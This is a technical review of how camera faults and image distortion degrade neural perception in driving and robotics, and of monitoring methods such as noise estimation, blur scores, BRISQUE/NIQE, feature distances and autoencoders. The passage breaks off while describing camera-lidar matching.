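# Detecting sensor noise and image distortion in camera data before they degrade neural perception

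## How camera images go wrong and what a monitor has to decide

A perception model is a neural network that turns camera images into output a machine can act on, such as boxes around other cars, the edges of a lane, the distance to a wall or a steering command. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras use them. The most common type, the object detector, draws a labelled box around each object it finds. Perception models learn mostly from clear, well-exposed images, but a camera on a working vehicle also produces images that are noisy, blurred, washed out by sun glare or partly blocked by mud on the lens.

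*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes how object detectors fail silently on degraded images. A detector's predictions can remain confident after the image has deteriorated, and a badly damaged image may produce no bounding boxes, just as an image of an empty road would.

A monitor is a system that checks whether a camera image is fit for the perception model, then raises a warning or grades the damage. It has to detect distortion, meaning any change that makes the image misrepresent the scene. Distortions include blur, glare, compression damage, dirt on the lens, and noise, which is random variation in pixel values that does not come from the scene. Most of the research concerns driving, where failing to detect a pedestrian can lead to injury or death.

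### From the lens to the data link

Ceccarelli and Secci, in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (published online in 2022), give the most complete catalogue of how a vehicle camera can fail. They divide the camera into five parts: the lens, the camera body, the Bayer filter (a mosaic of tiny colour filters), the image sensor and the image signal processor (ISP). The ISP turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. They then apply failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in reliability engineering that lists how each part can fail, why, and with what result. The method normally ends by ranking the failures by risk. Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the reference data to rate them credibly, so their catalogue lists possible failures but not how often they occur.

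An image can go wrong at the lens, or at the windscreen or protective cover often in front of it, even when the electronics behind the lens work perfectly. Dirt, water and ice on these surfaces are called soiling. Raindrops leave small spots, a sheet of ice can block the whole view, and a sharp fall in outside temperature causes condensation, which produces halos in the image. Gravel can scratch or crack the glass. A low sun causes glare, which washes out contrast, and flare, a row of coloured spots from reflections between the lens elements. Defocus can occur when the focusing mechanism fails, heat evaporates its lubricant, or the part that compensates for vibration breaks.

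The sensor gathers light for a set exposure time. If the camera or an object moves during that time, the object smears across neighbouring pixels, which is called motion blur. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but collects less light, which makes the image noisier. Images taken at night from a moving camera therefore have some blur and some noise.

A camera sensor is a grid of millions of light-sensitive sites, each of which converts incoming photons into electrons. Circuits then amplify the charge and convert it into a number. Shot noise arises because photons arrive at random, and read noise arises in the electronics that measure the charge. Fixed-pattern noise arises because some sites respond slightly more strongly than others to the same light, an effect called photo response non-uniformity. This variation is random from one site to the next but repeats in every frame, so a manufacturer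 can measure it once and correct for it. According to *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020), camera firmware often removes such fixed components before anyone receives the raw file. A dead pixel is an extreme case, a site that no longer responds and leaves a permanent dot. The catalogue also lists banding, in which parallel lines run across the picture, and the very rare bright lines that a lidar (a laser range-finder) burns into the sensor.

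Clipping happens at the same stage. Each site can register only so much light, and everything brighter comes out as the same maximum value. A clipped headlight or sunlit wall appears as a flat white patch, and later processing cannot recover the lost detail.

The ISP then fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, sharpens edges, straightens the bulge from a wide-angle lens and removes the coloured fringes that appear because glass bends each wavelength differently. Any of these steps can fail or stop halfway, and Ceccarelli and Secci list a separate failure for each. For instance, when colour reconstruction fails, the picture comes out pixelated and greenish, since the Bayer filter has two green cells for every red and every blue one. A working ISP can also do damage by smoothing away faint texture along with the noise. Compression comes last and saves space by discarding fine detail.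 At strong settings, it leaves visible block edges and smears.

The image then travels to the computer that runs the perception model. The Ceccarelli and Secci catalogue more or less stops at the camera's output. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the data link and the software that handles the frames. Its fault-injection toolkit has 41 routines for cameras. One cuts off the lower half of a frame, another delivers frames late by one, two, four or eight frames (0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second), and a third imitates a crash in the camera's driver software by repeating the last healthy frame for as long as the fault lasts. Because the repeated frame is undamaged but out of date, a monitor can't detect the fault from that frame alone and needs the preceding frames or the time stamps.

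Faults also combine. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, so that both the crack and the condensation scatter light.

### The noise in a raw image

Noise is the one distortion on this list with a simple and widely accepted formula, at least for raw images. For a pixel whose expected value is *s*, after subtraction of the constant offset that cameras add to keep readings positive:

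variance of the pixel value = *a* × *s* + *b*

The term *a* × *s* is shot noise. If a site collects *N* electrons on average, and the arrivals are random and independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, *N*. The electronics multiply the count by a gain *g*. The mean becomes *gN* and the variance *g*²*N*, which is *g* times the mean, so the coefficient *a* is the gain. *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) builds the model from a scaled Poisson variable plus an independent Gaussian one.

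The constant *b* is the variance that remains in complete darkness, mostly read noise. The part that arises before the amplifier grows with the gain, while the part added after it does not. Heat in the sensor also adds random noise to *b*, so images get noisier as the camera heats up.

For a sensor with a gain of one and read noise of 5 electrons, *b* is 25. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a variance of 10,025 and a standard deviation of about 100, so its signal-to-noise ratio (the signal divided by the standard deviation) is about 100. A pixel that collects 100 electrons has a variance of 125, a standard deviation of about 11 and a ratio of about 9. At 25 electrons, the two variance terms are equal and the ratio is 3.5. Dark pixels lose far more of their information than bright ones, even though their noise is smaller in absolute terms. A pedestrian in dark clothes beside a lit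 road can therefore have a very low signal-to-noise ratio in an otherwise good picture.

The brightness of the finished picture doesn't reliably show how noisy it is. If the same pixel receives a quarter of the light at dusk and the camera raises its gain fourfold, the pixel comes out as bright as before. But it now represents 2,500 electrons, and its signal-to-noise ratio has fallen from about 100 to about 50, or slightly lower if the electronics after the amplifier add noise. The noise parameters therefore vary from image to image as the gain setting changes, and they also differ between sensors at the same setting, as *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* (2020) notes.

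Anyone with access to the camera can measure *a* and *b* directly. The usual procedure, described in *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024), is to photograph evenly lit surfaces, take frames without light, plot the variance against the mean, and fit a straight line, whose slope is *a* and intercept is *b*. For footage from an unknown camera, software usually has to estimate both parameters from the images.

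The straight-line model covers only pixels that have not saturated, a condition that *A Bayesian Hyperprior Approach for Joint Image Denoising and Interpolation* (2017) states explicitly. In a clipped region, such as an overexposed sky, every pixel has the same value, so the measured variance drops to zero and a monitor that measured only noise would rate the region as the cleanest part of the frame.

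The formula holds for raw data, but most perception models receive processed colour images. The ISP, which converts raw data into these images, changes the noise in several ways. The most important change for a monitor is that noise in neighbouring pixels becomes correlated.

Colour reconstruction, or demosaicing, is enough to correlate the noise in neighbouring pixels. Each sensor site records only one colour, and the ISP estimates the other two from the sites around it. In the simplest method, the green value at a red site is the average of the four adjacent green sites. If each of those has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise at each of the four neighbours, up from zero before demosaicing. Real ISPs use more sophisticated interpolation, but any method that uses neighbouring values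 also spreads their errors. Noise reduction averages over larger areas and spreads the errors further, and sharpening then amplifies what is left. The pixel-sized grain of the raw image becomes soft blotches that can look like texture in the scene.

The ISP also applies a tone curve that brightens the shadows, and wherever the curve is steep it magnifies the noise along with the signal. After that, noise variance no longer changes linearly with brightness. *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) reports that the noise distribution changes significantly between the raw image and the finished one, and *YOND* (2025) notes that raw images have stable, well-defined noise because they have not yet gone through the ISP's unknown nonlinear steps. A monitor can therefore test the noise against a known law if it has access to raw data, but further down the chain it has to account for the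 effects of a particular manufacturer's ISP.

### How much harm the faults do

Ceccarelli and Secci then measured how these camera failures affect perception. They wrote software that simulates the failures on clean images and applied it in 130 settings to images from KITTI, a public set of street scenes recorded from a moving vehicle in Karlsruhe. They ran six object detectors on the altered images to find cars. Four of the detectors used a single camera and were tested on 480 images. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, used stereo pairs and were tested on 500 pairs, with only one image in each pair altered. Detectors were scored by average precision (AP), which ranges from 0 to 100% and rises as a detector finds more of the labelled cars and draws fewer false boxes. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70%.

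The harm ranged from almost none to total. Lens flare cut the AP of the object detector FastBox from 87% to 60% and that of SqueezeDet+ from 89% to 57%. Strong blur left no object detector above 60%, even though a person could still make out the vehicles. Losing colour was worse. When the Bayer filter failed, the images turned grey and AP fell below 10% for most of the object detectors, none of which had been trained on altered colours. DSGN, whose second camera still worked, lost only 3% in locating cars in the image, but 19% in locating them in space. Banding and up to 500 dead pixels had little effect, lowering AP from 88% to 84% at worst. Most of the object detectors also tolerated most of the scratches and dirt, although Ceccarelli and Secci caution that the result depends heavily on which image of a scratch or raindrop the software overlays on the scene.

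A second experiment tested the failures in a closed loop. A driving agent with one front camera drove through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and had to reach a destination within a time limit and without a collision. It made 150 runs with clean images and 150 with each of 17 failures, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. There were 4 collisions in the clean runs, 5 in the runs with a single dead pixel and 6 in the runs with banding. The agent did worst with a black image, blur, noise, condensation or a broken lens. Some runs with a completely black image still counted as successes because the car could reach its destination by driving straight down an empty road.

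The object detectors mostly tolerated scratches on the KITTI images, but a broken lens was among the most harmful faults for the driving agent. These results are compatible because the agent worked from a much smaller image, had to plot a path rather than find cars, and the overlay may have been different. They suggest that the same fault does not always cause the same amount of harm, so a monitor could not look up the harm in a table.

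Combined faults make such a table even harder to draw up. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* identifies and classifies 30 "noise factors", meaning anything that disturbs a car camera's output. It models two of them in software, obstruction and windscreen distortion, which are always present and independent of each other. Deep neural networks then processed images with each factor alone and with both together. The drop in performance with both was not simply the sum of the separate drops. Tests that apply one fault at a time, as the KITTI experiment did, can therefore misjudge the effect of a real view that is wet, dirty and slightly warped, by an amount that can't be known in advance.

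These measurements used networks that are now old, and earlier networks were more fragile in at least one respect. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, set 4% of pixel values to black in photographs of birds. People could hardly tell the difference, but accuracy fell by 20% for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two leading image classifiers of the time, and by 10% for a third, VGG19. Dead pixels had a milder effect on the KITTI object detectors, but they made up a smaller share of the image. Even in the driving agent's small images, 384 by 160 pixels, 500 dead pixels would be less than 1% of the total, and KITTI frames are larger. Telling 200 species of bird apart also depends on finer detail than finding a car.

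Current models are better, but they still lose accuracy on damaged images. In 2026 Becker and colleagues tested several recent versions of YOLO, the most widely used family of fast object detectors, and RT-DETR, a rival built on transformers. They added synthetic distortions at five levels of severity to everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as severity rose, and the size of the drop varied considerably between distortions.

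The most damaging distortion seems to depend on the pictures. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), strong blur and noise did the most damage on COCO, while changes in brightness did little. On the study's own pictures of tools, brightness changes were among the worst distortions and blur among the mildest, apparently because a blurred tool keeps its overall shape and colour. According to the study, part of the difference may also arise because its software added noise to the tool pictures before shrinking them, which averages some of the noise away. A monitor that inspects the full-size frame may therefore warn about noise that never reaches the perception model.

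The effect of noise also depends on what is in the scene. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors that accept free-text descriptions of what to look for, found that noise degraded detection less for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels than for those smaller than 32 by 32. Almost all of the models were highly robust when the image contained a single object, but their robustness began to fall above three objects and levelled off at around ten. This is a problem for driving, because a car most needs early detection of distant pedestrians on crowded streets, who appear small and among many other objects.

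In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tied the measurement to a braking decision. They ran YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, an earlier transformer design, on simulated drives towards a stop sign, and used recordings from a real test vehicle as a qualitative check. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, did the most harm, and the harm grew with distance to the object. Distance matters because the car has to recognise the sign while it can still stop. At 30 miles an hour, with a reaction time of one second, it needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 on wet. In bad weather, the car therefore has to recognise the sign from further away, even though the sign is harder to recognise at that range.

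### Three questions for a monitor

A monitor can try to determine whether an image is distorted, what kind of distortion it has and how strong it is, or whether the perception model will fail on the image. Papers and product descriptions often treat these as one question, using terms such as "image quality", even though a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

Whether an image is distorted depends only on the image, so a monitor that warns about banding is right to call it a distortion. The same warning is probably wrong as a prediction that the perception model will fail, because banding lowered AP by at most 4 points. The grey pictures lead to the opposite error. They look sharp, well exposed and free of noise to a person, so a monitor that checked only for blur, noise and exposure would pass them, but most of the object detectors in that experiment were close to useless on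 them.

The remedy for a distortion depends on its type. For example, a wiper can help with mud but not with a dead sensor row. Appearance alone may not be enough to identify the type. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each distortion by both its source in the imaging chain and its visible effect, because the two don't always correspond. Defocus, motion and excessive noise reduction in the ISP all produce what people call blur, but motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, defocus varies with the distance of the object, and ISP smoothing is often uniform across the frame.

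The strength of a distortion is harder to determine. Researchers usually make synthetic distortions in numbered levels of severity, but Becker and colleagues show that these levels differ between software packages. Two packages both offer a "Gaussian blur" with levels 1 to 5, but level 3 in one does not match level 3 in the other. The steps between levels within a single package are also uneven. In the fault toolkit of Possenti and colleagues, severity runs from "mild" to "extreme", and nobody has yet calibrated those settings against damaged hardware. Images from a real road have no severity number at all. A monitor that reports "severity 3" rates the image on the scale of its own training data, and somebody still has to find out what that rating means for a given camera.

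Whether a degraded image causes a failure depends on the perception model as much as the picture, and on how failure is defined. A usable definition sets a limit in advance, for example that average precision must not drop by more than ten points. Vassilev and colleagues use a more concrete definition, which requires their models' average confidence that a stop sign is present to exceed a set threshold while the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance. Because stopping distance increases with speed, the same foggy image can be acceptable at 20 miles an hour and a failure at 50.

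Whichever question a monitor answers, three figures describe how well it does so. Take 1,000 frames, of which 100 are truly bad:

| | Monitor warns | Monitor does not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad frames | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable frames | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of bad frames on which the monitor warns, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable frames on which it warns, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Neither figure depends on how common bad frames are, but the share of warnings that are correct does. In the table, 80 of 125 warnings are correct, or 64%. If only 10 frames in 1,000 were bad, the same monitor would catch 8 and raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be wrong. At ten frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate means 30 false warnings for every minute of acceptable frames. Practical systems can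 require several warnings in a row before they act, but this delays their response.

Most monitors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the engineer chooses the threshold above which the score triggers a warning. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. In their work on self-aware object detection, Becker and colleagues use clean images to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate and then keep it fixed, though a change of camera may require a new setting.

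AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate bad frames from good ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad frame as worse than a random good one. Suppose three bad frames score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad frame has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that cause more false alarms than any driver would tolerate, two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a false alarm rate of 1%.

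All three figures also depend on which pictures the test counts as bad. Becker and colleagues count every artificially degraded picture as bad, and they state that they do not aim to predict whether individual detections are correct. If "bad" instead meant that the object detector fell below its limit, the same scores on the same pictures would give a different AUROC, possibly a much lower one. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 for finding distortion may therefore still fail to predict whether the car will miss a pedestrian.

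## Detecting distortion without labelled examples

Labelled images of real camera faults are scarce. Chen, Liu and Pei point out in *Cross-modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring* that real faults occur rarely and at random, which makes it hard, if not impossible, to collect enough of them to train a monitor. Many monitors therefore work without labelled faults. Some calculate a property of the image that distortion changes in a known way, such as noise or sharpness. Others learn what clean images look like and warn when a new image is too different, and a few compare the camera with a second sensor. All of them still need some clean images, if only to set the warning threshold.

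### Measuring noise

The classic noise estimate comes from the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone, who published it in the 1990s. It uses wavelets, which separate the fine detail in an image from its coarser structure. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block contains the values *p* and *q* and the bottom row contains *r* and *t*, the finest diagonal coefficient is

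*d* = (*p* − *q* − *r* + *t*) / 2

Where the scene is uniform or brightens steadily across the block, it cancels out and *d* contains only noise. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of *d* is 4σ²/4 = σ², so *d* has the same standard deviation as the pixel noise.

Edges in the scene also produce large values of *d*, which would distort an average. The estimate therefore uses the median of the absolute values, which a small number of large ones barely affects. For noise that follows a bell curve, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero. The median of |*d*| is then 0.6745σ, which gives

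estimated σ = median of |*d*| / 0.6745

A median of 3.4, for example, means noise of about 5. The calculation takes a few additions per pixel and needs no training. It gives one noise estimate for the whole frame, even though noise in a raw image grows with brightness.

Fine texture inflates the estimate, because gravel and foliage also change from one pixel to the next. On a noise-free surface whose pixels alternate like a chessboard between 5 levels above the average and 5 below, every block gives |*d*| = 10, and the estimate is 14.8 when it should be zero. The median reduces this error when texture covers only part of the frame, but does not remove it. If foliage fills 30% of the frame and its coefficients are all larger than those from the noise, the median rises to the 71st percentile of the remaining coefficients. The estimate is then about 3.2 when the true noise is 2.

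Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) describe the same difficulty with adversarial noise, small changes that an attacker designs to fool a network. They write in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* that fixed or statistical thresholds on wavelet coefficients can't reliably separate such noise from real fine detail.

Smoothing by the ISP causes the opposite error. Suppose independent noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the ISP replaces each pixel with the average of a two-by-two neighbourhood. The variance falls from 100 to 100/4 = 25, so noise of 5 remains. To find what the wavelet estimate makes of it, number the original noise values in a three-by-three area from *n*1 to *n*9, row by row. The four smoothed pixels in the block are

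- *p* = (*n*1 + *n*2 + *n*4 + *n*5) / 4
- *q* = (*n*2 + *n*3 + *n*5 + *n*6) / 4
- *r* = (*n*4 + *n*5 + *n*7 + *n*8) / 4
- *t* = (*n*5 + *n*6 + *n*8 + *n*9) / 4

In *p* − *q* − *r* + *t*, the five values that the averages share all cancel, and only the corners survive:

*d* = (*n*1 − *n*3 − *n*7 + *n*9) / 8

The variance of *d* is 4 × 100/64 = 6.25, and its standard deviation is 2.5. The estimate is therefore 2.5, although the image contains noise of 5 and the sensor produced noise of 10. It is low because it measures only the finest detail, where averaging removes the most noise, and hardly registers the coarser blotches that remain.

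Even colour reconstruction has this effect. If the ISP averages four neighbours for each missing green value, the same calculation gives *d* a variance of 3σ²/16, so the noise reading in the green channel is only 43% of the sensor's noise before any deliberate noise reduction. A manufacturer could measure that factor for a given camera and correct for it, but many ISPs smooth more strongly in low light, so one correction would not fit every frame.

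Another way to estimate noise is to look for flat patches, where the scene hardly changes. The software cuts the image into patches of, say, 8 by 8 pixels, calculates the variance in each, and treats the lowest variances as noise. If the flat patches cover a range of brightness, they also show how noise varies with brightness.

This method works better on smoothed images. On the smoothed noise from the example above, a flat 8-by-8 patch gives an average estimate of about 4.9, close to the remaining noise level of 5, although it can't recover the original 10 either. A large gap between the patch and wavelet estimates could be a sign that something has smoothed the image. But a variance estimated from 64 independent pixels is uncertain by about 18%, so choosing the patches with the lowest variance favours those whose noise happened to be low, and the software has to correct for that. It must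 also discard clipped patches, which would otherwise be chosen as the flattest. A view full of leaves or people may have no flat patches.

### Measuring blur

Blur spreads edges over several pixels. A common sharpness measure detects this with the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its surroundings:

*L* = sum of the four neighbouring pixels − 4 × the pixel itself

The sharpness score is the variance of *L* over the image. At a sharp edge of height *h*, *L* equals *h* on the dark side and −*h* on the bright side. If blur spreads the same edge evenly over four steps, *L* is *h*/4 and −*h*/4 at the two ends of the slope and zero in between, so the edge contributes a sixteenth as much to the score.

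Independent noise raises the score by adding (16 + 4)σ² to the variance of *L*. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 adds 2,000, so a blurred but grainy night image can score as sharper than a clean daytime one. A monitor that uses this measure therefore also has to deal with the problems of estimating noise. The score also depends on the scene, since an empty motorway under a plain sky has few edges even in perfect focus. Comparing each frame with earlier ones from the same camera helps with this. Motion blur is harder to detect, because edges parallel to the movement stay sharp and may keep the score high.

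### BRISQUE and NIQE

A no-reference quality score rates an image without a clean copy to compare it with. Chen and colleagues mention such scores as a way to monitor a vehicle's camera during a drive. Two of the best known are BRISQUE, which Anish Mittal, Anush Moorthy and Alan Bovik published in 2012, and NIQE, which Mittal, Rajiv Soundararajan and Bovik published soon after. Both rely on a regularity in natural photographs. Subtract the local average brightness from each pixel and divide by the local contrast, and the results for a clean photograph follow a curve close to a bell shape:

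normalised value = (pixel − local mean) / (local standard deviation + 1)

Distortion changes that curve. Blur makes its peak narrower and its tails relatively heavier, whereas added noise thins the tails. BRISQUE turns this into a score in five steps:

1. Convert the image to brightness values and normalise every pixel, using a weighted seven-by-seven neighbourhood for the local mean and standard deviation.
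2. Fit a generalised bell curve, proportional to exp(−(|*x*|/β)^α), to the normalised values. Record its shape α and its variance, which makes two numbers.
3. Multiply each normalised value by its neighbour in four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals). Fit a lopsided version of the curve to each set of products and record four numbers from each, which makes sixteen. Blur makes neighbours more alike and noise makes them less alike, and both effects change the products.
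4. Halve the size of the image and repeat, for a total of 36 numbers.
5. Feed the 36 numbers to a regression model that outputs the score.

The last step of BRISQUE is a regression model that Mittal and colleagues trained on distorted photographs that people had rated. BRISQUE therefore depends on labelled distortions, although an engineer who installs it doesn't need to supply any labelled examples.

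NIQE keeps the 36 numbers but drops the ratings. Its developers calculated the numbers for patches from 125 clean photographs, using only the sharper patches, and summarised them by their mean *m*₁ and covariance *S*₁ (a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together). NIQE calculates the same summary, *m*₂ and *S*₂, for the patches of a new image. The score is the distance between the two:

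NIQE = √[(*m*₁ − *m*₂)ᵀ ((*S*₁ + *S*₂)/2)⁻¹ (*m*₁ − *m*₂)]

BRISQUE is the only measure so far that was fitted to human ratings, and a score that agrees with people may not track a perception model's accuracy. NIQE's weakness is that its model of a clean image comes from those 125 photographs, and a clean wide-angle frame of a dark road may differ greatly from all of them. Recalculating *m*₁ and *S*₁ from clean frames taken by the engineers' own camera probably helps, but those frames must include night and rain, or the monitor will flag both as faults.

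Neither score uses colour, so BRISQUE and NIQE would hardly react to the grey pictures that defeated most of Ceccarelli and Secci's object detectors.

### Distance from clean images

Instead of choosing the measurements by hand, an engineer can take them from a neural network. Each layer of a trained network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The monitor calculates the features *z* for many clean images, stores their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance:

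*D* = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

The covariance Σ scales each feature by how much it varies on clean images. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first but only 0.5 in the second. With 512 features, Σ has 131,328 separate entries, so estimating it reliably takes many clean images or a simplifying assumption. Other versions skip the covariance and measure the distance to the nearest stored clean images.

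The result depends heavily on the choice of network and layer. A network that learned to give clean and noisy photographs of a dog the same label may have discarded the noise by its last layer, which helps recognition but makes that layer poorly suited to detecting noise. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that two networks trained on the same data do not necessarily learn the same features. A distance measured in one network's features may therefore be a poor guide to which distortions cause errors in another, including the perception model that the monitor is supposed to protect.

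According to the survey, deep methods of this kind are more likely than conventional ones to detect changes in scene content. This sensitivity has a drawback for a distortion monitor, because images from a car's first tunnel or first snowfall can be far from the clean images in feature space even when the camera works perfectly.

### Reconstruction error, and why it can miss the distortion

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An encoder *f* turns the image *x* into a shorter list of numbers, *h* = *f*(*x*), and a decoder *g* turns the list back into an image, *x̂* = *g*(*h*). Engineers train the pair on clean images to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. *DeepGuard* (2021), for example, trains autoencoders on normal driving and scores new frames by the mean squared difference over all *n* pixels:

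reconstruction error = (1/*n*) × Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

A frame triggers a warning if its error exceeds a threshold. Some systems set this threshold by fitting the errors on clean images with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that suits positive numbers, and choosing a point far out in its tail.

This approach assumes that the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only clean images, so that any distortion appears as a difference between its input and output. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), another survey, calls this assumption unproven and warns against relying on it in safety-critical uses. Training doesn't guarantee that it holds, because the autoencoder is trained to copy its input accurately and may copy noise or dirt too. If it copies a distorted image perfectly, the error is zero, however severe the distortion.

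Collin and De Vleeschouwer (2020), in *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections*, tested autoencoders on close-up photographs of carpets, cables, screws and other industrial products with real defects. Their basic autoencoder compressed an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 8,192 numbers, an eighth of the original. Its copies were blurry, which raised the error on intact areas as well as defective ones. They then added skip connections, which carry fine detail from the encoder straight to the decoder. This made the copies sharp, but the network tended to copy the defects too, so they disappeared from the difference image.

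Their remedy was to paste an artificial stain, an irregular ellipse of random size and grey level, onto each training image and to train the network to output the image without it. Measured by AUROC and averaged over 15 product categories, the four combinations performed as follows:

| Autoencoder | Trained on clean images only | Trained to remove artificial stains |
|---|---|---|
| Without skip connections | 0.74 | 0.75 |
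| With skip connections | 0.62 | 0.89 |

A score of 0.62 is not far above guessing, and for carpets the basic autoencoder trained on clean images reached only 0.43. Training with artificial stains improved detection, but only for the network that could produce sharp enough reconstructions. This training required no real defects. However, product defects are local marks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same method would expose noise or blur across a whole street scene. Collin and De Vleeschouwer also note that a defect that contrasts poorly with its surroundings produces a small error even when the network removes it correctly.

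Blur may lower the reconstruction error. A linear autoencoder, the simplest kind, keeps the patterns that account for most of the variation between clean images, which are mainly coarse, and discards the rest. Its error is the average energy in what it discards. Independent noise spreads evenly over all patterns, so if the autoencoder keeps one pattern in eight, the noise adds 7/8 of its variance to the error. Blur removes fine detail that the autoencoder would have discarded anyway, so the error falls. Practical autoencoders are not linear, but they also lose fine detail first, so a blurred or fogged frame could have an unusually low error and pass as clean. A second threshold to flag unusually low errors would be a simple precaution.

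Poor reconstruction can also cause false alarms. *ILeSiA* (2024), a system that monitors a robot's tasks through a camera, raised a risk flag on a normal frame because its autoencoder's reconstruction left out the peg the robot was handling. The suggested fix is to fine-tune the autoencoder on new images after each run. This would need care, since an autoencoder fine-tuned on faulty images learns to reproduce the faults.

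Averaging the error over pixels is also a problem because the resulting threshold has no semantic meaning, as *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) notes. Suppose the autoencoder erases a distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels of a 1,242 by 375 frame, and each of those pixels is wrong by 50 levels. The mean squared error rises by about 5, whereas a harmless brightness difference of 5 levels over the whole frame raises it by 25. The paper proposes running the same perception software on the original and reconstructed images and comparing the classes found in each. This gives more weight to objects but requires running perception twice.

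Some evidence from driving suggests that reconstruction error is useful. The 2024 survey of safety monitors cites its use in a simulator to anticipate an autonomous car's misbehaviour when conditions such as the weather changed. *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* reports high accuracy in detecting images that an attacker has altered to misdirect a steering network. Such alterations are a narrower class of problem than the faults of a working camera, so a method that detects them will not necessarily detect those faults.

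### DriveGuard repairs images

DriveGuard is an autoencoder that restores damaged driving images but does not detect distortion. In *DriveGuard*, Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides use it to restore each frame before a segmentation model labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They mention that the approach would allow a detector of image degradation but write that this "goes beyond the scope of this work".

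Unlike a reconstruction monitor, DriveGuard was trained on pairs of images, one clean and one with synthetic noise, lines or blank regions. Papachristodoulou and colleagues trained it to produce the clean image from the damaged one, and left one frame in four undamaged so that it would also learn to leave good images alone. The best version also takes the previous frame as input, and could fill in blank regions that the single-frame versions could not. With this version, the segmentation model labelled 68% of pixels correctly, averaged over five noise levels including no noise, compared with 53% for a plain autoencoder and 55% for the better of two conventional filters. On clean images it labelled about 75% correctly, the same as without DriveGuard.

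One could turn DriveGuard into a monitor by measuring how much it changes each frame. Papachristodoulou and colleagues did not test this, so the monitor's recall and false alarm rate are unknown.

The work before and after DriveGuard doesn't supply one either. In *Towards Artificial-Intelligence-Based Cybersecurity for Robustifying Automated Driving Systems Against Camera Sensor Attacks*, Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2020) aimed "to first detect and then reduce" the effect of attacks on camera data. Their experiments measured the harm, and the strongest noise cut the accuracy of even their largest segmentation model almost in half. The 2026 report by Pikoulis and colleagues, to which Kyrkou contributed, presents two more recent methods, LightPure and VisionGuard, which repair adversarial changes to camera images. LightPure alternates between shrinking small wavelet coefficients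 and restoring detail with a small network, and runs at 17 frames a second. VisionGuard uses a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in repeated steps, and cuts the number of steps from 1,000 to as few as 30. To detect attacks, the report uses other methods, such as checking whether object detection and segmentation agree.

Repairing images without first detecting which are damaged can reduce accuracy on the undamaged ones. On a standard set of small photographs, VisionGuard lowered a classifier's accuracy on undamaged images from 93.8% to 89.8%, and a compressed version for small computers lowered it to 80.6%. A monitor that sent only suspect images for repair would avoid most of that loss. Repaired images also need checking, because a network may fill in a covered area wrongly. *REVIVE* (2026), which restores images from a lens that a vandal has covered or dirtied, sits between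 the camera and the object detector and treats the restored frame as provisional. If confidence in the restoration is low, the car should rely on its other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or stop safely.

### Matching the camera with lidar

Cars with a lidar can check the camera against measurements that don't come from a lens and an image sensor. Chen and colleagues, who work at Huawei, built a network that measures how well a camera image fits the lidar points recorded at the same moment. Software first projects the points onto the image, which gives a sparse map of distances. One branch of the network then processes the image and another the distance map. Both use only the early layers of a standard image network, which keep fine spatial detail. Each branch outputs a feature vector at every position, *I* for the image and *L* for the lidar, and training applies one of two penalties:

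- for a matching pair: ‖*I* − *L*‖²
- for a mismatched pair: max(*m* − ‖*I* − *L*‖, 0)²

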